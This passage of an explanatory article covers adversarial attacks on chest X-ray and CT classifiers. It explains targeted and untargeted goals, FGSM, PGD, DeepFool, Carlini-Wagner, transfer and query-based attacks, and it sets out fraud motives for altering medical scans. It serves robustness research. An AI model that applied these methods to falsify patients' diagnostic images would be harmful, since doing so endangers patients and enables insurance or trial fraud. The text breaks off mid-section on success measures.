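# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on chest X-ray and CT classifiers

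## What is an adversarial attack on a chest X-ray or CT classifier, and what makes it targeted?

An adversarial attack on a medical image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too faint to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. A human reader still sees the same anatomy and disease. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change to its pixel values the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the one the attacker chose beforehand, such as "no finding" on the X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

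Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three medical classifiers, including one that detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and argued that the economics of health care give several parties a reason to carry out such attacks. Attack research on chest X-rays remains "comparatively limited", according to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026).

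### From pixels to a diagnosis

A chest radiograph usually measures about 2000 by 3000 pixels, far more than most neural networks take in. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) resized the radiographs in its public collection to 1024 by 1024 and rescaled their brightness with the display settings stored in each file. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) shrank them further to 224 by 224 for its pneumonia detector, then normalised the pixel values with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs on which the network was first trained. Such a network receives a grid of about 50,000 brightness values, to which an attacker adds a second grid of the same size, called a perturbation. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images, or slices, and a CT classifier takes in single slices or a block of them.

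The last layer of the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. If the image must receive exactly one answer out of *m*, a function named softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Because the total is fixed, one class can gain only what the others lose.

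A chest X-ray often shows several diseases at once, so softmax is unsuitable. A multi-label classifier instead applies a sigmoid function to each disease's logit, $p_c = 1/(1+e^{-z_c})$, which gives each disease a separate probability between 0 and 1. A cut-off then turns each probability into a yes or a no. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a pneumonia detector with one sigmoid output and an extended version with fourteen. The fourteen probabilities need not add up to a fixed total, so an attacker can in principle raise one without changing the others.

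### The datasets

The form of a classifier's output depends on the labels in its training data. ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients, each with up to fourteen disease labels. It extends an eight-disease collection by Wang and colleagues, who used software to extract the labels from radiologists' written reports. They tested the method on hand-labelled reports from another collection. For pneumothorax, 90% of the software's positive labels were right, and it found 82% of the true cases. When an attack moves a classifier's output away from the "true" label, that label is therefore sometimes already wrong.

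*CheXpert* (2019) is larger, with 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients. Its labels cover fourteen observations and mark where the radiologist's report was uncertain.

Each image in COVIDx is labeled as normal, COVID-19, or pneumonia from another cause. The version used in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* had 13,569 training images, of which only 152 showed COVID-19, and 231 test images, of which 31 did.

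*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists an earlier attack on the dataset of the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American trial of low-dose CT for lung-cancer screening.

### The perturbation budget

Write *x* for the original image, *x′* for the altered one, *y* for the true label and *C(x)* for the classifier's answer. In the notation of Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an adversarial example meets two conditions:

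$$C(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The second condition is a proxy for the requirement that a person see no difference. Epsilon is the perturbation budget, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number. Two norms are most common in the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker can alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than epsilon. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

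A budget means little without its pixel scale. A limit of 8/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) equals 8 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, but a limit of 8 on the 0-to-1 scale would let any pixel change to any value.

The choice of norm also matters for a radiograph. If an attacker shifts every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by 8/255, the largest change is about 0.03, and the Euclidean length is 224 times that, or about 7. Within the same Euclidean length, the attacker could instead turn 49 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Those pixels could form a 7 by 7 square, roughly a centimetre of chest across, which is enough to cover a small lung nodule. A radiologist would also miss a nodule that had been painted over, so the result is no longer an adversarial example in the medical sense. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception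 perfectly. In radiology, the budget is a proxy for unchanged diagnostic content, which only a human reader can confirm.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights and gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would change the output. Dong, Fu and colleagues add that if the classifier is defended, the attacker also knows the defence and can design the attack to get past it.

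A black-box attacker lacks all this but can train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and hope for transfer, meaning that the same adversarial example also fools the real classifier. The attacker can also send the classifier many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from the probabilities it returns. If the classifier returns only its final answer, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two answers, but gets less information from each query. A real system might also limit the number of queries.

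The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" only for attacks that query the classifier, and "no-box" for attacks that rely on transfer alone. They call an attack "gray-box" if the attacker needs full access to the classifier while training a perturbation generator but no access when using it. In many other papers, "black-box" means any attack that isn't white-box. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, for example, use the term for attacks that never query the victim classifier.

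A white-box attack requires the classifier's weights, which a hospital is unlikely to release. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argue that withholding them gives little protection, because developers of medical classifiers mostly fine-tune the same few networks pretrained on ImageNet and tend to publish which one they used. An attacker could therefore build a close copy. In the group's own black-box test, the substitute had the same architecture as the victim, so the result shows what a well-informed outsider could do.

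### Untargeted and targeted goals

For a classifier that gives one answer, the two goals differ by a single symbol. An untargeted attack succeeds if

$$C(x') \neq y$$

and a targeted attack succeeds if

$$C(x') = t, \quad t \neq y$$

where *t* is the class that the attacker chose. Take an X-ray from COVIDx that shows COVID-19. An untargeted attack succeeds whether the classifier answers "normal" or "pneumonia". A targeted attack with "normal" as its target fails if the answer comes out as "pneumonia", although the classifier is just as wrong. Some papers write "nontargeted" for untargeted, and *CoRPA* (2025), which describes an attack on chest X-rays, puts the untargeted aim at the level of the whole system, as a broad disruption of its accuracy.

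A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as trying every wrong class as a target and keeping the one that needs the smallest change. A perfect untargeted attack therefore never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted attack on the same image. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on which class is the target, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. In medicine, the attacker's purpose determines the target, which may be the easiest class to reach, the hardest, or one in between.

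### When the two goals coincide

When a classifier has only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because there is only one wrong answer. If a classifier that chooses between "pneumothorax" and "no finding" correctly labels an image as pneumothorax, any error on that image must be "no finding". With softmax, the two probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the probability of the correct class is the same as raising that of the wrong one.

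The pneumothorax classifier that Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked had two classes. They used only the ChestX-ray14 images labeled "pneumothorax" or "no finding", and they describe their attacks as "targeting the incorrect answer in every case". Because each image had only one incorrect answer, that phrase describes an untargeted attack equally well. Much of the early evidence on chest X-rays comes from two-class tasks, so a paper that calls its attack targeted has not necessarily shown that an attacker can choose which of several wrong answers the classifier gives.

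The coincidence holds for one correctly classified image at a time, and it breaks down in several situations.

With three or more classes, the easiest error to cause may be useless to the attacker. Suppose a COVIDx classifier gives an image a probability of 0.50 for COVID-19, 0.45 for other pneumonia and 0.05 for normal. An untargeted attack succeeds with a small perturbation that changes the prediction to "pneumonia", but the patient is still diagnosed with a lung infection. A targeted attack aimed at "normal" has to raise the lowest of the three scores above both others.

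The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks is wider for multi-label classifiers. Fourteen yes-or-no answers allow 2^14 = 16,384 combinations, and all but the true one are errors. An untargeted attack on a patient with pneumothorax might succeed just by adding a false "infiltration" to the list, with the pneumothorax still on it. A targeted attacker must specify the whole list, or at least the entries that matter. Even "normal" is a demanding target, because Wang and colleagues code it as a vector of all zeros instead of giving it its own output. The attacker must therefore bring every disease that is present below its cut-off and keep every absent one there.

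Targeted and untargeted attacks can also differ when there are only two classes, if a single perturbation, called a universal perturbation, has to work on many images. To make a two-class classifier wrong on every image, it would have to push healthy images towards "pneumonia" and diseased ones towards "normal", whereas a targeted universal perturbation pushes every image towards the same class. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested untargeted universal perturbations on chest X-ray classifiers, using 270 normal and 270 pneumonia images. On two networks, VGG16 and VGG19, the perturbations changed about half of the answers, because most images ended up in one class and half of the images already belonged to it. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, VGG16 put most images in "pneumonia" and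 VGG19 put most in "normal". An attacker who wanted diseased images classified as "normal" would have succeeded against VGG19 and failed against VGG16, but could not have learned this from the share of changed answers, which was close to 50% for both.

### Who might want which attack

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues give hypothetical examples of attackers in the American health system. They start from the premises that billing fraud is already common (they cite an estimate of up to 272 billion US dollars for 2011) and that insurers will probably begin to require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they pay.

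Under such a rule, a dishonest clinic would want false positives. A positive chest X-ray often justifies better-paid work such as a biopsy, a CT scan or surgery, so the clinic's target is "disease present". *The Threat of Adversarial Attack* raises a similar risk for CT, in which someone seeking insurance money alters scans without COVID-19 so that the classifier labels them as COVID-19. An insurer would want the opposite. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues give an example from eye surgery, where an insurer adds noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it would have to cover. On a chest X-ray, the equivalent target would be "no finding".

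Their last example is drug companies. Trials of cancer drugs often measure the amount of tumour on chest CT, and a regulator might one day leave that measurement to a neural network. A company could then perturb the scans to make its drug look effective. The target would be a smaller measurement rather than a particular class.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues also explain why a fraudster might perturb an X-ray instead of submitting another patient's. Radiographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a substitution by comparing the new image with the patient's old ones. A perturbed image still comes from the right patient. If the fraudster alters only borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway, a human reviewer would have trouble proving fraud. The fraudster does need access to the digital file before it reaches the classifier.

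All of these attackers want a particular answer. A clinic that needs "pneumothorax" gains nothing if the classifier answers "hernia". Untargeted attacks better suit someone who wants the system to fail or to lose its users' trust, and Dong, Chen and colleagues mention terrorism and unfair competition as possible future motives. They also suit developers who want to know how easily their own classifier breaks. An untargeted success rate on a classifier with many possible answers is therefore only weak evidence about the fraud scenarios that most papers cite as their reason for concern.

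Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, March 2019) that cutting-edge adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context", although cruder manipulation of billing codes was rampant. A review published that October, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". Both statements are now seven years old, and neither rules out a later attack on a working radiology system or one that nobody noticed.

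## How is an attack on a single image constructed?

Most attacks on a single image reuse the machinery of training. During training, a developer keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead. For a classifier that gives one answer, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of a given class *c*:

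$$J(x, c) = -\log p_c(x)$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the class has a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x J$. This gradient has one value per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

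An untargeted attacker changes the pixels to raise $J(x, y)$, the loss for the class *y* that the classifier currently predicts, while a targeted attacker changes them to lower $J(x, t)$, the loss for a chosen class *t*. If the classifier is right about the original image, *y* is the true label. If it is wrong, an untargeted attack may accidentally correct the mistake, which is one reason to attack only images that the classifier gets right.

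### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They gave the untargeted form, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the targeted form beside it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)\\
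\text{targeted:}\quad & x' = x - \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, not its size, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, such as a pixel brighter than white. The attack requires one pass of backpropagation.

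Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small step can change a classifier's output so much. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If no pixel may change by more than epsilon, the perturbation that increases the score most moves each pixel by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. With an epsilon of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

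### A worked example with three classes

A linear classifier might sort 224 by 224 greyscale chest X-rays, with pixel values from 0 to 1, into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixel values plus a constant. One X-ray might get logits of 5.0 for COVID-19, 4.0 for pneumonia and 2.0 for normal.

COVID-19 leads pneumonia by 1.0. How fast an attacker can reduce that lead depends on the difference between the two classes' weights at each pixel. Suppose that the absolute differences sum to 100, an average of about 0.002 per pixel. If the attacker moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that favours pneumonia, the lead shrinks by 100 times epsilon. A change of 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.6 grey levels out of 255, brings the image to the boundary between the two classes, and any larger change makes the classifier answer "pneumonia". For any other class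 *j*, the budget needed to draw level is

$$\epsilon_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_1}$$

where the lower part is the sum of the absolute weight differences.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the lead. If all the differences were equally large and each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the lead would typically change by about 0.0045 instead of 1.0.

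Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to output "normal". The score for that class is 3.0 below the score for COVID-19, and its weight differences from COVID-19 sum to 150, so the attacker needs a budget of at least 0.02 per pixel, or about 5 grey levels. With a budget of 4 grey levels, an untargeted attack on this X-ray can succeed, but no algorithm can make the classifier output "normal".

Even 0.02 may be too little, because the target class must score higher than every other class, including pneumonia. Suppose each pixel change that favours normal over COVID-19 also favours pneumonia over COVID-19, but only two-thirds as strongly. At 0.02, normal's score equals COVID-19's, but pneumonia has gained 2.0 on COVID-19 and is 1.0 above both. Normal started 2.0 below pneumonia and gains on it by only 50 times epsilon, so the attacker needs 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. If the pixels' effects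 on normal and pneumonia, each relative to COVID-19, were unrelated, pneumonia would stay roughly where it started relative to COVID-19, and slightly more than 0.02 would be enough.

A targeted attack does not always need a larger perturbation than an untargeted one. An attacker who wants "pneumonia" needs the same 0.01 as an untargeted attacker, because pneumonia is the nearest wrong class. The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest logit. If the weight differences between normal and COVID-19 summed to 400, the attacker could reach "normal" at 0.0075, a smaller perturbation than "pneumonia" requires, even though normal has the lowest logit of the three. Once the perturbation budget is large enough to reach every class, both kinds of attack succeed on the image.

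FGSM uses the gradient of $J(x, y)$ without finding which class is nearest in this sense. The gradient combines the pulls towards all the wrong classes and weights each by the class's current probability. In the example, pneumonia's probability is about seven times that of normal, so an untargeted step moves the image mostly towards pneumonia even if normal is closer.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

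In a deep network, unlike a linear model, the gradient of each logit changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so halfway through a large step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used FGSM to attack Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Increasing the budget from 2 to 32 grey levels hardly helped, as the network's error rate stayed between 63% and 69%.

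The same three researchers' remedy was to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big\}\\
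\text{targeted:}\quad & x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, t))\big\}
\end{aligned}$$

where alpha is the step size. The clipping returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest value allowed. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 3 must stay between 0 and 11. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16.

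One targeted attack always uses the class that the network considers least likely for the original image as its target. This choice was meant to avoid the uninteresting mistakes that untargeted attacks often produced on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses the same updates but starts from a random point within the budget:

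$$\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & x_0 = x + u, \quad \text{each } u_i \text{ random between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon\\
\text{untargeted:}\quad & x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big)\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, t))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) uses the targeted version with a random start. The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it. When the budget limits the largest pixel change, projection is the same as BIM's clipping. When the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is epsilon.

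The random start matters because a gradient search climbs to the nearest peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. An attacker can therefore run PGD from several starting points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 points around each of a few test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The peaks were about as far apart as random points would be, but nearly equal in height, so an image has many quite different perturbations that work about equally well. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD. Their results on digits and small photographs support this, but they did not test it on radiographs.

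The step size has to suit the budget. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST (scale 0 to 1), and 7 steps of 2 grey levels for a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can move from its original value to the limit and partly back. The search ends before it reaches the limit if the steps are too short, and pixels jump from one limit to the other if they are too long. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, report that iterated attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size. They drew it at random instead, and did better than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation.

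The number of steps and random starts can change how robust a classifier appears. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial digits kept 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and one random start, but 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 starts. PGD finds only the strongest adversarial example that its steps and starts reach, although Dong and colleagues' survey of medical attacks presents it as a way to obtain the strongest one. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

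### DeepFool

FGSM, BIM and PGD accept a budget and look for the worst image within it. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It treats the network as linear around the current image. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients, which estimates the distance to the boundary with that class. It then moves the image to the nearest boundary:

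$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\min_{j \neq y} \frac{|z_j - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla z_j - \nabla z_y \rVert_2}, \qquad
r = \frac{|z_{\hat{\jmath}} - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla z_{\hat{\jmath}} - \nabla z_y \rVert_2^2}\,\big(\nabla z_{\hat{\jmath}} - \nabla z_y\big)$$

Because the network is not linear, the step *r* usually misses the true boundary, so DeepFool recomputes the step at the new point and repeats until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

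The choice of the nearest boundary is what makes the original DeepFool purely untargeted. Its formula for the L-infinity norm uses the same ratio as the worked example. It would compare 0.01 for pneumonia with 0.02 for normal and choose pneumonia, and the attacker has no way to ask for "normal". An obvious change is to skip the search over classes and set $\hat{\jmath} = t$:

$$r_t = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla z_t - \nabla z_y \rVert_2^2}\,\big(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_y\big)$$

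That is not enough by itself because, as the example showed, a third class can score higher than both *y* and *t* at the boundary between them. A targeted version would have to compare *t* with whichever class currently scores highest, and stop only when the classifier predicts *t*.

On GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, the Euclidean length of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This measure favours DeepFool, which minimises Euclidean length, while FGSM limits the change to each pixel, but that alone cannot explain a 25-fold gap. DeepFool is a greedy search, and its designers do not claim that it finds the smallest possible perturbation.

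### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also look for the smallest perturbation, but their method accepts any target. They turn the requirement that the classifier answer *t* into a quantity *f* that falls to zero or below when the target catches up with the leading class. They then minimise the size of the perturbation δ and this quantity together:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

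$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & f(x') = \max\big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\big)\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Carlini and Wagner state only the targeted version, and the untargeted version reverses the comparison. On the X-ray in the worked example, *f* starts at 3.0 for the target "normal" and at 1.0 for the untargeted attack. The targeted version compares *t* with the strongest other class at every step, so it accounts for a third class overtaking *t*, which the simple change to DeepFool could miss.

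The constant *c* sets how much weight the search gives to producing a wrong answer relative to keeping the perturbation small. If *c* is too low, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If it is too high, reaching the target dominates the search and the perturbation is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value for each image by binary search. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of *c* and ran an optimiser for 10,000 steps on each. The attack is therefore much slower than FGSM, although none of their runs took longer than a few minutes per image.

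Kappa sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the highest other logit. With kappa at 0, the attack stops optimizing the logits as soon as the prediction changes. A higher kappa requires a larger perturbation but improves the chance that a different classifier makes the same mistake.

Carlini and Wagner keep pixels between black and white without clipping by writing each pixel as ½(tanh *v* + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and letting the optimiser vary *v* freely. If the attacker saves the final image as an ordinary 8-bit file, each pixel must also be rounded to a whole grey level. This rounding rarely weakens an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1. Carlini–Wagner perturbations are often so small that rounding undoes some of them, so a further search adjusts single pixels until the attack works again.

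Using logits instead of probabilities also avoids a rounding problem. When a network is extremely confident, softmax gives one class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. FGSM and related attacks then have no direction in which to change the image, and the network looks robust even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

### How much more a target costs in practice

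Carlini and Wagner compared attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. They set no limit on the perturbation, so an attack failed only if it never reached its goal. The distances below are the average largest pixel change on a scale from 0 to 1, with the share of successful attacks in brackets.

| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
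| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| BIM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

With the strongest attack, reaching the least likely class took 2.5 times as much change per pixel as an untargeted attack. The gap was wider in Euclidean length, at 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. FGSM almost never reached a chosen class at any budget, so its failures are due more to its single step than to the target's distance. A researcher who tests targeted attacks only with FGSM will greatly overestimate a classifier's resistance to them.

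These gaps may not be the same size in radiology. A random target on ImageNet is one of 999 wrong classes and is rarely the nearest. With three classes, as in COVIDx, a random target is one of only two wrong classes and is the nearer of them half the time.

An untargeted algorithm can cause fewer errors than a targeted one, so a careful evaluation tries both. In one comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, at a budget of 16 grey levels, Inception v3's accuracy was 25.9% under untargeted BIM and 0.7% under BIM aimed at the least likely class. These figures count only correct answers, so they don't show how often the network gave the chosen class. But every image that the targeted attack caused the network to misclassify is also an untargeted success at the same budget, so the untargeted attack failed to find many adversarial examples within that budget.

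### Variants built to transfer

A long search on a substitute model can make an attack transfer less well, because the search may exploit quirks of the substitute that the real classifier does not share. Two modifications of BIM are designed to prevent this.

The momentum variant keeps a running total *g* of the gradients from earlier steps and moves the image in the direction of the total. A direction that appears in only one or two steps has little effect on it. Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, who compared attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, give the untargeted form. The targeted form follows from the usual change of class and sign:

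$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & g_{k+1} = \mu g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, y) \rVert_1}, \quad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1})\}\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & g_{k+1} = \mu g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, t) \rVert_1}, \quad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1})\}
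\end{aligned}$$

The factor μ sets how much of the old total survives each step, and the division stops a single large gradient from dominating.

The diverse-input variant transforms the image at random before it computes the gradient. With probability *p*, Rao and colleagues resize the image at a given step, and otherwise leave it alone. Writing *T* for this random transformation, the attacker follows

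$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_k), y))\}\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_k), t))\}
\end{aligned}$$

A perturbation that works only at one exact alignment of pixels does not survive this treatment.

Rao and colleagues trained four networks on CheXpert, built untargeted adversarial examples on each and tested them on the other three. They measured the damage by AUROC, the probability that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. The momentum and diverse-input variants both lowered AUROC further than PGD did in all twelve pairings, though often only slightly. For example, when the attacks were built on DenseNet121 and tested on ResNet50, AUROC was 0.28 with PGD, 0.24 with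 momentum and 0.20 with diverse inputs. The perturbation budget was 0.3, but the paper doesn't state the pixel scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, the budget is 77 grey levels, which anyone would see, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the amount of damage.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded from ImageNet tests that single-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones. On chest X-rays, this held only when Inception v3 was the substitute. With the other three networks as substitutes, the iterated attack PGD transferred better than the single-step attack FGSM in every pairing.

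An attacker can also combine several substitutes. When Rao and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and attacked the average with diverse inputs, AUROC on VGG16, which they had left out of the average, fell to 0.15, compared with 0.28 for the best single substitute. These tests were all untargeted. Transferring a targeted example is harder because the second classifier has to make the same mistake as the first.

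### Attacks that need no gradients

Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from the classifier's probabilities. The simplest one brightens one pixel slightly, submits the image, records how the probability changes, and repeats this for each pixel. For a 224 by 224 image, a full gradient estimate takes more than 50,000 queries, and a 20-step attack takes about a million. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns. An untargeted attacker looks for changes that lower $p_y$, and a targeted attacker looks for changes that raise $p_t$.

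When the classifier returns only a label, a small change to the image usually doesn't change that label, so the attacker learns little from it. A label-only attack therefore starts with an image that already gets a label the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, this can be any image that the classifier labels differently from the original, even pure noise. For a targeted attack meant to get a COVID-19 X-ray labeled "normal", it could be another patient's X-ray that already gets that label.

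The attacker blends this starting image with the patient's own X-ray and uses binary search to find the point where the classifier's answer changes. Ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then tries small random moves and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without losing the desired answer. A targeted attacker must reject more of these moves, because a wrong answer other than *t* does not count. If the attacker stops too early, the image is still a visible mixture of two chests and does not qualify as an adversarial example.

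One-pixel search is a score-based attack whose budget limits how many pixels may change but not the values they can take. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) applied it to chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. Each candidate solution specifies a pixel's column, row and new grey level. One image has nearly 13 million candidates, too many to try them all.

Tsai and colleagues search among them with differential evolution, a method that imitates natural selection. It begins with 100 random candidates. In each generation, it makes 100 new ones, each by adding half the difference between two randomly chosen candidates to a third:

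$$a' = a_1 + 0.5\,(a_2 - a_3)$$

The attack then compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps the better one. In an untargeted attack, "better" means a lower probability for the original class, and the search stops when any candidate changes the label. In a targeted attack, it means a higher probability for the target class, and the search stops only when the classifier assigns a candidate to that class. The limit of 100 generations allows about 10,000 queries per image.

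On a set of normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia X-rays, Tsai and colleagues found it easier to make the classifier label normal images as diseased than the reverse. But the two directions also differed in the type of attack. The attacks on normal images were untargeted, so either disease counted as a success, whereas the attacks on diseased images had to produce the label "normal". A second set had only two classes, normal and pneumonia, which removes that difference. On that set, changing more pixels caused more normal X-rays to be labeled "pneumonia", but the attack failed in the other direction even with extra pixels. The classifier probably accounts for part of this result. Without any attack, it labeled 35% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia and missed no case of pneumonia, so many normal images may already have been close to the decision boundary.

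## How is success measured for targeted and untargeted attacks?

A success rate is the share of images on which an attack reached its goal. Papers differ on which images they include and on what counts as reaching the goal, so the same predictions can yield several success rates. For example, the test set in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* has 231 X-rays: 100 normal, 100 with pneumonia from another cause and 31 with COVID-19. Suppose a classifier labels all of them correctly before the attack.

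### The fooling rate

The usual measure of an untargeted attack is the fooling rate, which has two versions. One compares the classifier's answer on each perturbed image $x'_i$ with its answer on the clean image $x_i$. The other compares it with the true label $y_i$:

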